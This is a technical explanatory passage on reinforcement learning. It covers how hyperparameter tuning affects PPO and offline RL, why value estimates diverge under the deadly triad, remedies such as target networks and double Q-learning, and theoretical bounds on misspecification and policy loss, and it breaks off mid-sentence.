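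Good settings can stop working after even a small change to the task. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Nolle, Cusack and colleagues (2025) tuned PPO to park a simulated car in a perpendicular space. The same settings worked for spaces at 25 and 50 degrees but failed for parallel parking, even after the researchers adapted the reward. Parallel parking needed different learning rates, more data per update, larger batches and longer training.

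### 160,000 policies from fixed datasets

Agents that learn from fixed datasets need tuning too. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 fixed datasets, using nearly a million hours of graphics-processor time. Half the datasets come from Atari games and half from continuous control tasks, such as simulated robots and mazes. Some of the algorithms learn values, and others imitate the recorded behaviour. The researchers ran most combinations of algorithm and dataset 200 times, with different settings each time.

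Tuning changed which algorithm looked better. On 49 datasets, the researchers compared their tuned policies with the original programs, run with the published settings or the closest available ones. BCQ and IQL are two value-learning methods that avoid relying on actions missing from the dataset. BCQ did better with the published settings, but IQL did better after tuning. Plain imitation also did better than its reputation suggests. On Atari, a simple network that copied only the better episodes ranked first.

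Scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Running more seeds therefore cannot correct a comparison in which one algorithm has poor settings.

Omi's team measured how much each setting mattered by its rank correlation with the score. On Atari, the learning rate had the strongest correlation for all five algorithms tested. In continuous control, the most influential setting depended on the algorithm. It was the discount factor for BCQ, the number of hidden units for Decision Transformer (which predicts actions from a desired return), and the strength of the penalty on the policy for ReBRAC. A few settings usually dominated. For BCQ, the top three of 11 accounted for a median of 71% of the total correlation, compared with 27% if all had mattered equally.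 But the dominant settings often changed from one dataset to the next.

A rank correlation only detects effects that run mainly in one direction. If scores rise and then fall as the learning rate increases, the correlation can be close to zero even though the learning rate matters a great deal. So these figures may understate the importance of settings that work best at middle values.

The same pattern appears when agents gather their own data. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) found that one or two settings mattered much more than the rest on each task, but which ones did depended on the task. For PPO, the learning rate mattered most on Acrobot (swinging up a two-jointed pendulum), the clip range on an ordinary pendulum, and λ in a small grid world. Someone who tunes only the learning rate will often miss the setting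 that matters most.

Good values can still overlap between tasks. Omi's team pooled the best 10% of trials from each training environment and used the median of each setting as a new default. On 25 environments left out of this calculation, the new defaults reached an IQM of 0.70, compared with 0.47 for the defaults of a popular software library. (A score of 1 equals the average return in the dataset.) Tuning separately for each environment reached 0.93, so the new defaults gave half that improvement without any tuning trials on the new environments.

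The researchers recommend 25 to 50 trials for those who do tune. In continuous control, most of the improvement came within that range, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. On Atari, the ranking was fairly stable after 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising.

Omi's team scored each policy by letting it play 100 episodes in the environment. Someone with only a fixed dataset could not choose settings that way, so the tuned scores overstate what they could expect.

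### Choices that exist only in the code

Some influential choices never appear in a paper's list of hyper-parameters. In 2020, Logan Engstrom and colleagues examined such details in the code for PPO and its predecessor, TRPO. They attributed most of PPO's advantage to these details rather than to the difference between the algorithms, according to *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020). Andrychowicz's team followed up with a much larger study.

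Andrychowicz's team built one program with more than 50 such choices as options and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots, for one or two million steps each. Varying everything at random didn't work, since one bad value can prevent learning. So they varied related choices together, always including the learning rate, and left the rest close to PPO's defaults. For each value of a choice, they report the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly the best score to expect from 20 random attempts.

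The policy's starting point mattered a great deal, although papers rarely mention it. Making the initial weights in the policy network's last layer 100 times smaller, so that the first actions are close to zero whatever the robot observes, improved performance on the humanoid by 66%. Rescaling the observations was crucial on four of the five robots. Rescaling the value targets was crucial on two and clearly harmful on a third. Limiting how far the value function can move in an update, which the original PPO code does but the PPO paper doesn't mention, made results worse.

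Other settings were easier to get right. A learning rate of 0.0003, a discount factor of 0.99 and a λ of 0.9 all worked reasonably well on every robot, though the discount factor was still worth tuning for each. Neither the choice between two common optimisers nor rescaling the advantages within each batch made much difference. These results come from short runs on five related tasks, and the Atari results above are a reason not to use these settings as defaults elsewhere.

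The study also found that when the rest of the code was the same, PPO's clipped update beat the alternatives on four of the five robots and was among the best on the fifth. The update therefore deserves some of the credit for PPO's performance. The alternatives did not include TRPO, so this result does not contradict Engstrom's conclusion about the gap between PPO and TRPO.

### Letting a program do the tuning

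Grid search, the traditional way to tune, tries every combination of a few values per setting. A grid with three values per setting needs many runs but tests only three learning rates. *Random search* draws every setting at random for each run, so 50 runs test 50 different learning rates. This works well when one or two settings matter much more than the others and nobody knows in advance which they are.

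*Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model to the results so far to predict the score from the settings, then tries a combination whose predicted score is high or very uncertain. Other methods save effort by starting many short runs and continuing only the promising ones. DEHB, for example, combines this approach with an evolutionary search that mixes and alters good settings.

*Population-based training* tunes the settings while it trains the agents. It runs several agents in parallel and pauses at intervals to compare them. It then replaces the worst agents with copies of the best, including their trained networks, and slightly changes the copies' settings before training resumes. This produces a schedule of settings that can change during a run.

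Eimer's team compared these approaches in 2023. On three games from Procgen, the hand-tuned baseline came from a search of 810 runs. DEHB had a slightly better average rank than the baseline with budgets of 16 runs (1.7 against 2.0) and 64 runs (1.0 against 1.3). Random search and the population-based methods were less reliable. Three games and three repetitions of the tuning are weak evidence for a difference this small, but they suggest that a tuner can match careful hand-tuning with far fewer runs.

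Automatic tuning can also select settings that are good only for the seeds it used. On Acrobot, where lower scores are better, DEHB found PPO settings that scored 71 during tuning but averaged 341 on new seeds. The settings found by random search went from 78 to 137. Scoring each candidate on three seeds often helped, but using five or ten frequently made the final result worse. Eimer and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results only on seeds not used for tuning.

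### Why the best setting can shift during a run

An agent's data and targets change as it learns, so the best learning rate early in training may not be the best later. Mohan, Benjamins and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AutoRL Hyperparameter Landscapes* by dividing training into three or four phases. In each phase, they trained agents with 128 combinations of settings and five seeds, then used the best agent's network as the starting point for every run in the next phase.

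The best combination of learning rate and discount factor changed from one phase of training to the next for DQN balancing a pole and PPO controlling a two-legged walker. The best settings were more stable for SAC controlling a hopping robot. Its best discount factors stayed in the same range, and more learning rates worked well towards the end of training.

The researchers ran each algorithm on only one task and did not test whether a changing schedule beats the best fixed setting. Eimer's comparison also provided little practical evidence for such schedules, where one population-based method usually changed its settings at most once per run.

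The two teams disagree about short trial runs. Mohan's team suspects they are misleading, because settings that work early may not work later. Eimer's team found that agents with good settings tended to learn quickly from the start, and their most dependable tuner was DEHB, which relies on short runs. For choosing one fixed setting, this finding is stronger evidence than the suspicion, but a good schedule for changing settings during training could still do better.

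### The experience that papers don't count

Suppose a team tries 50 combinations of settings with five seeds each, for 10 million steps per run. The search uses

50 × 5 × 10 million = 2.5 billion steps

The resulting paper usually shows a learning curve that ends at 10 million steps. At the speed of an Atari game, 10 million steps are about eight days of play, and 2.5 billion are more than five years. The reported steps also understate the total on benchmarks for learning from little data, where trying 20 combinations with five seeds each at 100 thousand steps takes 10 million steps per game, a hundred times the official limit.

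How much of the search to include in an algorithm's sample count depends on how well the settings carry over to other tasks. If one search serves a hundred later tasks, each task's share is small, which makes good defaults appealing, as well as DreamerV3's single configuration for many tasks. If every new task needs its own search, all of that search's trials count. The studies above fall between these extremes. Omi's transferred defaults, for example, achieved half the improvement of full tuning. Some of the runs are for measuring an algorithm reliably, and someone who only wants one working agent could skip them.

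The burden of trying many settings is easy to overlook because most experiments run in simulators, as Wang, Sakhadeo and colleagues (2022) point out in *No More Pesky Hyperparameters*. A simulated robot can fall over repeatedly without harm, but a bad setting can cause damage on a real robot or in a water treatment plant. *Automatic tuning of hyper-parameters of reinforcement learning algorithms using Bayesian optimization* (2021) likewise says that exhaustive searches suit reinforcement learning less well than supervised learning because gathering data is costly and risky.

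Wang's team proposes learning a simulator from records of the system's past operation, tuning the agent's settings in it, and then training the agent on the real system with the chosen settings. The simulator only has to be accurate enough to distinguish better settings from worse ones, even if it is too inaccurate to produce a good policy. But it must stay realistic for thousands of consecutive steps, and learned models tend to drift into impossible states over runs that long.

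## Why can value estimates run away when a network is trained on its own predictions?

Agents that learn values can fail in a way that no learning rate prevents. The cause is bootstrapping, which means training estimates toward targets that include the network's own predictions. If an update to an estimate also raises its target, the values can keep growing even when every reward is zero.

Value estimates can run away when an agent combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named this combination the *deadly triad* in their 2018 textbook, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The triad does not always cause failure, since DQN combines all three and still learned to play many Atari games.

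### Two states and one parameter

In *TD Convergence*, Asadi, Sabach and colleagues (2023) analyse a very small example that they trace to a 1997 paper by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy. In its simplest form, state A always leads to state B, and B leads back to itself. All rewards are zero, so both states are worth 0. The approximator has a single parameter, w, and gives A the value w and B the value 2w. Setting w to 0 makes both values correct, so an inability to fit the values, which the next section covers, is not why the estimates run away here.

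There are no actions to choose between, so Q-learning reduces to *temporal-difference (TD) learning*, which moves a state's value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For A, the target is 0 + γ · 2w and the current value is w. The error is (2γ − 1)w, and the update is

w ← w + α(2γ − 1)w

If γ is above one half, this pushes w away from zero. With γ = 0.99, a step size α of 0.1 and a starting w of 1, the target for A is 1.98, the error is 0.98, and w rises to 1.098. This also raises B's value to 2.196, so the next target is 2.174 and the error grows to 1.076. Each update multiplies w by 1.098, and after 100 updates w is about 11,500 times its starting value. A step size of 0.001 only slows the growth, so the same increase takes about 9,500 updates. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the correct answer, w = 0, as a repelling equilibrium,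 meaning that w stays at zero if it starts there but moves away from zero if it starts anywhere else.

Updating B has the opposite effect. Its target is γ · 2w, slightly less than its value of 2w, so the error is −2(1 − γ)w. Because B's value changes by 2 for each unit of w, gradient descent doubles the step, and w changes by −4α(1 − γ)w. Updating both states equally often therefore changes w by

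α(2γ − 1)w − 4α(1 − γ)w = α(6γ − 5)w

which is growth whenever γ is above 5/6. At γ = 0.99, an update of A adds 0.98αw and an update of B removes only 0.04αw. The values shrink only if B gets at least 24.5 updates for each update of A.

Asadi's team describes this as a contest between two forces. If w goes up by 1, A's value goes up by 1 but its target goes up by 1.98, so its error grows. B's value goes up by 2 and its target by 1.98, so its error shrinks slightly. A lower discount factor weakens the force from the targets in both states.

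### Removing one ingredient at a time

If the agent stores each value separately in a table instead of computing both from w, raising A's value doesn't change B's. A's value then settles at γ times B's, and both go to zero once the agent also updates B. If the agent keeps w but doesn't bootstrap, it waits for the actual return, which is 0, and each update of A moves w closer to zero.

Learning on-policy also stops the growth, because an agent that visits A must then go through B. Suppose an episode starts in A and, once in B, has a 10% chance of ending at each step. The agent then visits B ten times per episode on average. Each visit to B lowers w by 4(1 − 0.99 × 0.9)αw, or 0.436αw, so ten visits lower it by 4.36αw, while the single visit to A raises it by only 0.98αw. Even if the episode always ended after one visit to B, that visit would lower w by 4αw. Off-policy data can contain the step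 from A to B without the steps that follow it, and then no update corrects B's value.

The same argument holds for any number of states. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, measured errors by averaging their squares over the states, weighted by how often the policy visits each state in the long run. Taking one more step with the policy leaves these frequencies unchanged, so by this measure the errors in the next states' values are no larger on average than the errors in the current ones. Discounting then shrinks them by a factor of γ, and choosing the closest function that a linear approximator can represent does not enlarge them. The combined update is therefore a *contraction*, which means it always shrinks distances by at least a fixed factor, and repeating it leads to a single end point. As a result, on-policy TD learning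 with a linear approximator converges with probability 1 if the step sizes decrease suitably.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that for any other way of sampling the states, there is a problem and a linear approximator for which the values diverge. This is a worst-case result, and much off-policy data is harmless. In the two-state example, some split of the updates always prevents divergence. *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) proves convergence for problems in which movement between any two states is equally frequent in both directions, provided that γ stays below a limit that depends on how far the data differ from what the policy would produce. The proof does not cover the two-state example because the agent never returns from B to A.

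Value estimates can diverge even when learning is on-policy. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also constructed a nonlinear approximator that diverges on on-policy data, although they considered it somewhat contrived and left open whether an ordinary neural network could diverge too. *Selective Credit Assignment* (2022) points out that on-policy learning can diverge with a linear approximator as well, if the algorithm gives some experiences more weight than others.

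### Baird's example and the remedies for linear learning

The two-state example has fewer parameters than states, but value estimates can also run away when there are more parameters than states. Leemon Baird published an example of this in 1995. The version in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2025) has seven states and eight parameters, so the approximator could give every state any value. One action leads to a random one of six upper states, and the other leads to the seventh state. All rewards are zero and γ is 0.99. The agent estimates the value of always choosing the seventh state, but its data come from a policy that makes that choice only one time in seven.

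The parameters still go to infinity. All seven values share one parameter, which counts once in each upper state's value and twice in the seventh's. Raising the upper states' values therefore raises the seventh state's value by more, and every target is computed from that value. A policy that always chose the seventh state would spend nearly all its time there, and training on those visits would correct the error. In these data, only a seventh of the visits are to that state.

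The *Survey* contrasts this with TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s that also bootstrapped with a function approximator but learned from games played by its current policy. The contrast fits the theory, but the guarantee for linear approximators does not cover TD-Gammon, which used a neural network.

Baird's remedy was to make gradient descent account for the movement of the target. In the two-state example, this means minimising the squared error (2γ − 1)²w² directly. The update becomes w ← w − α(2γ − 1)²w, which shrinks w for any reasonable step size. In general, however, this method converges to different values from ordinary TD learning. Gradient TD, a later family of methods, avoids divergence by other corrections. Its first version was slow, but a variant called TDC is nearly as fast as ordinary TD learning, according to *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic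 Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The paper extends the proof of TDC's convergence to off-policy updates that spread each error back over many earlier steps.

Few deep reinforcement learning agents use these methods. Giving up one of the three ingredients also has drawbacks. A table cannot handle images, learning without bootstrapping has to wait for complete returns, and on-policy learning discards old data. DQN and its successors therefore keep all three and add techniques meant to weaken the feedback.

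### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Q-learning has a second source of growth in its value estimates, which the two-state example leaves out because it has no actions. The target uses the highest of several estimated values, and the highest estimate is likely to be too high by chance.

Suppose that an agent can go left or right and that both moves are worth 0. Each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher of the two is 1 unless both are too low, which happens a quarter of the time. The higher estimate therefore averages 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5, although each estimate is right on average. With four actions, the average rises to 0.875.

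Bootstrapping then passes this bias from state to state. If the same noise were present everywhere and never averaged out, the bias b of each estimate would satisfy b = γ(b + 0.5), which gives b = 49.5 at γ = 0.99. This figure is pessimistic because real agents correct some of their errors as they gather data, but it shows how a small bias in each target can become a large one. Unlike the deadly triad, overestimation also affects Q-learning with a table.

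*Double Q-learning* keeps two estimates of each value, using one to choose the action and the other to evaluate it. If their errors are independent, an action that the first estimate overrates by chance is not, on average, overrated by the second. In the example above, the average target is then 0, the correct value.

The correction can underestimate values when the actions differ. Suppose left is worth 1 and right 0, with the same errors as before. Ordinary Q-learning produces an average maximum of 1.25, which is 0.25 too high. Double Q-learning wrongly chooses right a quarter of the time, so its average is 0.75, which is 0.25 too low. An underestimate is usually less dangerous, because taking the maximum favours overestimated actions and so spreads their errors. TD3, an agent for continuous actions, further guards against overestimation by taking the lower of two networks' estimates.

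Double DQN applies the idea using the two networks DQN already has. The main network chooses the next action, and the target network evaluates it. The target network is an older copy of the main one, so their errors are related and the method only partly corrects the overestimation.

### What a target network changes

DQN originally used the target network to slow the feedback, and double DQN later gave it this extra role. In the two-state example, if the agent updates only A and refreshes the target every 100 updates, w moves towards 1.98 times its old value and stops there until the next refresh, so w roughly doubles in 100 updates instead of growing 11,500-fold. But it roughly doubles again after each refresh, and after 14 refreshes it has grown more than 10,000-fold.

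In Baird's example, a target network could stop the divergence. The eight parameters can fit any seven targets exactly, so an agent that fully fit them before each refresh would behave as if it stored the values in a table. Whether frozen targets stop divergence or only delay it therefore depends on the approximator and the data. Asadi's team proved that TD learning with a target network converges, for any number of updates between refreshes, as long as changing the parameters affects each estimate more than its target.

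### How often Atari agents diverged

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) tested how often this happens in practice. They trained variants of DQN with 336 combinations of settings on 57 Atari games, three times each, for a total of about 57,000 runs. Each run lasted about 20 million frames, or 5 million environment steps. They varied which network chose and evaluated the next action, how many real rewards the agent counted before bootstrapping, the size of the network, and the strength of *prioritised replay*, which draws transitions with large errors more often.

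The agents' rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so every true value had to lie within ±1/(1 − 0.99) = ±100. The researchers counted a run as *soft divergence* if any estimate went outside this range. This is a lenient test, since most true values were far smaller, so an estimate of 90 could also be badly wrong.

No run diverged without limit, in the sense of producing numbers too large for the computer to represent. Estimates often grew past a million early in training but usually fell back below 100 later. Soft divergence was common, and its frequency depended on the target:

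| Method | Network that chooses the action | Network that evaluates it | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | Main | Main | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | Target | Main | 33% |
| Q-learning with a target network | Target | Target | Below 33% |
| Double Q-learning | Main | Target | About 10% |

Van Hasselt's team designed inverse double Q-learning for this experiment. It reduces overestimation but still evaluates actions with the network it is training. The drop from 61% to 33% therefore suggests how much overestimation contributed, and the further drop to about 10% suggests how much it helps to evaluate actions with a frozen copy of the network instead. These percentages are averages over all the other settings, some deliberately extreme, so they do not measure how often an ordinary DQN agent diverges. Ordinary DQN also uses a target network, unlike the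 method in the first row.

The other three changes had these effects:

| Change | Plain Q-learning | Double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 real reward before the guess to 10 | 94% → 21% | Also fell |
| From uniform to strongly prioritised replay | 52% → 77% | 2% → 23% |
| From small to larger networks | 53% → 67% | About 10% throughout |

Counting ten real rewards helps because the bootstrapped guess is then weighted by γ¹⁰, or 0.90, instead of 0.99. Stronger prioritisation makes the data less like what the current policy would produce, as the triad predicts, but it also selects transitions whose estimates are far from their targets, so this mismatch may not be the whole explanation.

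Agents with unrealistic values usually scored worse, but the values did not necessarily cause the low scores, because some settings could both distort values and lower scores. For example, using only one real reward lets in more bootstrapping errors and also slows the spread of information about rewards. Some plain Q-learning agents had values around 1,000 and still played reasonably well. An agent picks the action with the highest value, so an error that raises the values of all actions equally does not change its choice. The best configuration used plain Q-learning, the least stable target, with ten real rewards, a large network and uniform replay.

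### Why larger networks did not behave like tables

Van Hasselt's team had expected larger networks to diverge less. A table never diverges in this way because each value has its own entry, and a network with more parameters should keep values more separate. When the team added a second parameter to the two-state example, the values grew at first but then returned to zero, which supported the idea. On Atari, though, larger networks had more soft divergence with plain Q-learning.

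Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, provide a way to see what was wrong with the expectation. For a small learning rate, one average update changes the list of all Q-values approximately as follows:

new Q = Q + α K D (target − Q)

D gives how often each pair of state and action occurs in the data. K measures how much an update for one pair changes the value of each pair. With a table, each update changes only its own entry, but in the two-state example, an update that raises A's value by 1 also raises B's by 2. The target contains the bootstrapped guess. These three ingredients of the triad multiply one another, so a weakness in one can amplify a weakness in another.

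Two consecutive Atari screens look almost the same, so a network of any size is likely to change their values together, and the target uses the second screen's value. K can therefore differ from a table's even when the network has enough parameters to represent separate values. The larger networks may also have taken larger steps, because Van Hasselt's team used the same learning rate for every size. Their optimiser, Adam, moves each parameter by a similar amount, so the network's output can change more when it has more parameters.

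Overestimation could also contribute. A larger network can fit more of the noise in its targets, which would give the maximum more errors to select. The flat rate of about 10% with double Q-learning is some evidence for this, since that method reduces overestimation. But double Q-learning also evaluates actions with a frozen copy of the network, and the experiment did not separate these explanations.

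The larger networks scored better despite their higher values, and the best-scoring agents used the two largest sizes. Even the largest had only two convolutional layers, so the result is weak evidence about the much bigger networks covered in a later section.

### When an update shrinks the error

Achiam's team also worked out a condition under which the update is a contraction for linear approximators, for which K stays constant. The learning rate must be small enough that no update overshoots its own target. The total spillover onto each pair from updates to all other pairs must also be at most (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) times the effect of the pair's own updates. This limit is about 5% at γ = 0.9 and 0.5% at γ = 0.99.

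Hardly any useful approximator meets this condition, because approximators are used to share information between similar states. The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. On-policy learning converges in the two-state example, even though the example violates the condition for every possible split of the updates. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is extremely restrictive and use it as a guide to what goes wrong.

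One likely failure combines spillover with missing data. Suppose the agent has never tried some action in a certain state. Updates for other actions and states may raise that action's estimated value, and the agent has no data to correct it. If the estimate becomes the highest for that state, the training targets for earlier states will include it. Raising those states' values raises the untested action's value again, and the cycle repeats.

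The team tested this explanation with an algorithm called PreQN, which adjusts each batch of updates to cancel the spillover between the transitions in it. PreQN learned stably on simulated robot tasks without a target network, double Q-learning or an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, and it scored close to or above the best algorithms of the time. These results are good evidence that spillover was a major cause of instability on those tasks. But PreQN requires a lot of computation, which helps explain why target networks are still the usual remedy.

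### Newer ways to control bootstrapping

Limiting what the network can output takes less computation. Murphy describes a 2024 proof that off-policy TD learning with a nonlinear network can converge if the last hidden layer is wide enough, its signals are normalised and the final weights are bounded. Normalisation limits the magnitude of the vector of signals entering the final layer, so the Q-value cannot exceed a limit set by the final weights. Even a screen unlike any in the data therefore cannot get an arbitrarily high value. An output limit alone would still allow values far above the true ones, so the proof's other conditions matter too.

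Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, describe another loop, which starts with a reward. Suppose that an agent moves left and scores a point. The update raises the value of moving left on that screen, and also on the next screen, because the two look alike. Moving left may then have the highest value on the next screen and enter the target for the first one, which raises both values again. If the agent keeps replaying this transition, the value approaches

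r / (1 − γ)

For a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the estimate approaches 100, even if the agent never scores again and the move's true value is 1. This would not count as soft divergence under Van Hasselt's test, because the estimate never exceeds 100.

As evidence for the loop, Chen's team counted how often the best next action matched the action just taken, in an agent playing the Atari game Alien. With 18 actions and batches of 32 transitions, chance would produce about two matches per batch, and the counts were consistently higher. But Alien takes place in a maze, where continuing in the same direction is often the right move, so matches could be frequent even without the loop.

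Their agent excludes the action that earned a positive reward from being the next action in the target. This breaks the loop but can lower the target when repeating the action is best. The agent trains several networks, with one choosing the next action and another evaluating it, and limits the targets using the returns along its greedy trajectories. It also resets layers in which a few parameters have grown far larger than the rest.

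On Atari 100k, this agent reached an IQM of 1.070, compared with 1.045 for BBF, a strong agent from 2023. Its median was higher (1.045 against 0.917), but its mean was lower (1.799 against 2.247). The IQM lead is about 2%, far smaller than the improvements that Agarwal's team needed dozens of runs per game to detect. The comparison also tests all the changes together, so we can't tell how much of the score came from controlling the bootstrapped targets.

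## What happens when the approximator cannot represent the true values?

In the two-state example of the last section, the approximator could represent the true values exactly, and training still drove its estimates away from them. In most real tasks, no setting of the parameters gives every state its true value. How much return does an agent lose by acting on the resulting estimates? And how many trials does it need to find a good policy when its approximator can come close to the true values but not match them?

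### Four terms and one small example

Suppose that state A leads to state B with no reward, and that in B the agent earns a reward of 1 and the episode ends. With γ = 0.9, B is worth 1 and A is worth 0.9.

An approximator that gives both states the same value c cannot match both true values, a problem called *misspecification*. The best choice is c = 0.95, which is off by 0.05 in each state, and more data does not reduce that error. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines misspecification to mean that the best predictor in the class keeps some error even with unlimited data and no noise. Theorists usually write ε for the largest error over all states under the best parameters, so here ε = 0.05.

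Suppose an approximator has one parameter w and gives A the value 0.9w and B the value w. Setting w to 1 makes both values correct, so the approximator satisfies *realizability*, meaning that it can represent the true value function.

Bootstrapping requires more than that, because the agent must also fit the intermediate targets that arise during training. One exact Bellman update of these values gives A the value 0.9w and B the value 1. The approximator can represent that pair only if w is already 1. It therefore violates *Bellman completeness*, the condition that the exact update of every representable function is also representable.

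The *inherent Bellman error* measures the size of the violation. It is the largest distance, over all representable functions, between a function's exact update and the closest function the approximator can represent. If w can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the worst case is w = 0. The update then gives A the value 0 and B the value 1. The closest representable pair is about 0.47 and 0.53, which is off by 0.47 in both states.

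An incomplete approximator can still learn. If the agent repeatedly refits w to the exact updates by least squares, with equal weight on the two states, the error in w shrinks by more than half in each round. The same procedure fails in the two-state example of the last section, where A had the value w, B had 2w and B led back to itself. At γ = 0.99, the exact update gives both states a target of 1.98w. Refitting to these targets changes the parameter from w to 1.188w, so the values grow by 19% per round. If the approximator were complete, each refit would match its targets exactly, and repeated updates would approach the true values as they do in a table.

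### Why a richer approximator can be worse

Adding functions to an approximator can only help realizability. Completeness is different. In the small example, start with a class that contains only the true values, 0.9 for A and 1 for B, and add one function at a time:

| Functions in the class (value of A, value of B) | Error of the best function | Inherent Bellman error |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 1) | 0 | 0 |
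| (0.9, 1) and (0, 0) | 0 | 0.9 |
| (0.9, 1), (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The first class is complete because the update leaves the true values unchanged. The second class is incomplete because updating (0, 0) gives (0, 1), which is not in the class, and the closest function in the class is off by 0.9. Adding (0, 1) makes the second class complete, since updating (0, 1) gives the true values, which the class already contains.

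Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) also note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that adding a single function can break completeness, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) adds that a richer class can violate it more severely. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025) explain in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* that this happens because the approximator must also represent the updates of all the functions it has gained. Switching to a larger network may therefore reduce the ordinary error while raising the inherent Bellman error. A table avoids this risk because it can represent every function and so is always complete.

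### What a value error costs the greedy policy

Suppose that training has finished and every state's estimated value is within ε of its true optimal value. The agent acts greedily: it looks one step ahead and takes the action with the highest reward plus discounted estimated value. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that, in any state, this policy loses at most

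2γε / (1 − γ)

compared with the best policy. They slightly tightened an earlier result by Dimitri Bertsekas.

The proof is short. Let L be the largest loss in any state, and look at the state where it occurs. The agent takes action b there although action a is best. It may have overrated the state that b leads to by ε and underrated the state that a leads to by ε. Both errors enter with a factor of γ, so choosing b costs at most 2γε. From the next state on, the agent keeps following its greedy policy, which loses at most L there, or γL after discounting. Therefore

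L ≤ 2γε + γL

and solving for L gives the bound. At γ = 0.9 the loss is at most 18ε, and at γ = 0.99 at most 198ε. An agent that ranks actions directly by an approximate Q-function, as DQN does, has a bound of 2ε/(1 − γ), or 200ε at γ = 0.99.

A very simple task can reach this worst case. Suppose an agent stands outside a room. Entering gives a reward of 0, and nothing more happens afterwards. Staying outside for another step gives a reward of −1.98. Both positions have a true value of 0, since the best policy is to enter. The agent estimates 1 for outside and −1 for inside, so ε = 1. At γ = 0.99, it values entering at 0.99 × (−1) = −0.99 and staying at −1.98 + 0.99 = −0.99. If it breaks the tie by staying, it loses 1.98 at every step forever, for a total discounted loss of 198.

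*Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) describes the bound as quite likely loose, and on most tasks it is. The loss reaches the bound only if the errors favour the wrong action at every step by the largest possible amount. An error in the Q-function causes no loss in a state where the best action's value exceeds every other action's by more than 2ε.

The bound is also uninformative unless the error is very small. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100. If the values are off by 0.51, about half a percent of their range, the bound already allows a loss of 100, the largest possible.

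Singh and Yee mention two further limitations. First, a policy that loses little discounted return may still fail at its task, for example when γ is low and the only reward comes from reaching a distant goal. Second, nobody can compute ε without knowing the true values. One can get an upper bound on ε by measuring how far a single Bellman update moves the estimates and dividing by 1 − γ, but this raises the factor in the loss bound from 198 to 19,800 at γ = 0.99.

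### One prize among a million leaves

The bound assumes the estimates are already good everywhere. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) studied how many trials an agent needs to reach such estimates. Their agents describe each pair of state and action by d given numbers, called features, and estimate its Q-value as a weighted sum of them. The features could be the outputs of the last hidden layer of a trained network. An episode lasts H decisions, and its total reward is at most 1.

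They proved that if such sums fit the Q-functions of all policies only to an error of order √(H/d), then on some problems the agent needs a number of trials exponential in H to find a policy within one half of the best. For an error of δ, the number is at least of order

min( number of states, 2^H, exp(dδ²/16) )

This holds even with only two actions and no randomness, and even if the agent knows every transition in advance and has to discover only the rewards. The difficulty therefore does not come from exploring an unknown environment, which a later section covers.

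In the hard problem, the agent moves through a tree, going left or right at each step, and after 20 choices it reaches one of 1,048,576 leaves. One leaf holds a prize of 1 and the others hold nothing. Even if the agent knows the tree's layout, without a hint it can only try leaves until it finds the prize, which takes about half a million trials on average.

The features can let the approximator fit the Q-functions well without revealing where the prize is. Suppose each leaf has a random vector of length 1 in a space of d dimensions. When d is large, random vectors are almost perpendicular, so the dot product of two different ones is close to 0, while the dot product of any vector with itself is 1. If the weights are the prize leaf's vector, the weighted sum is 1 for that leaf and nearly 0 for every other. The same construction works higher up the tree, where only one position on each level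 leads to the prize. Because this works wherever the prize is, someone could assign all the vectors before hiding it, so they contain no information about its location.

By a lemma that goes back to William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss, 8 ln(k)/ε² dimensions are enough to keep the product of any two of k such vectors below ε. A million leaves and an error of 0.1 require about 11,100 features. A tree with 40 successive two-way choices has 1.1 trillion leaves but needs only twice as many features. This also explains the √(H/d), since the product of two random vectors is typically around 1/√d and the largest of 2^H such products is about √H times larger.

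Agents that learn a policy directly face the same difficulty. In the tree, 20 signs describe the best policy exactly, one for left or right on each level, but the agent still has to search a million leaves to find them. Du, Kakade and colleagues proved an exponential bound for this case too, even when a linear rule separates the best action from the other by a clear margin in every state.

### Why the same error is harmless in supervised learning

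Suppose that a supervised learner gets the same features and a random sample of leaves with their values, and is graded on its average error over other random leaves. It can predict 0 everywhere and be wrong about one leaf in a million. More generally, as Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, point out, the average squared error after n examples is of order

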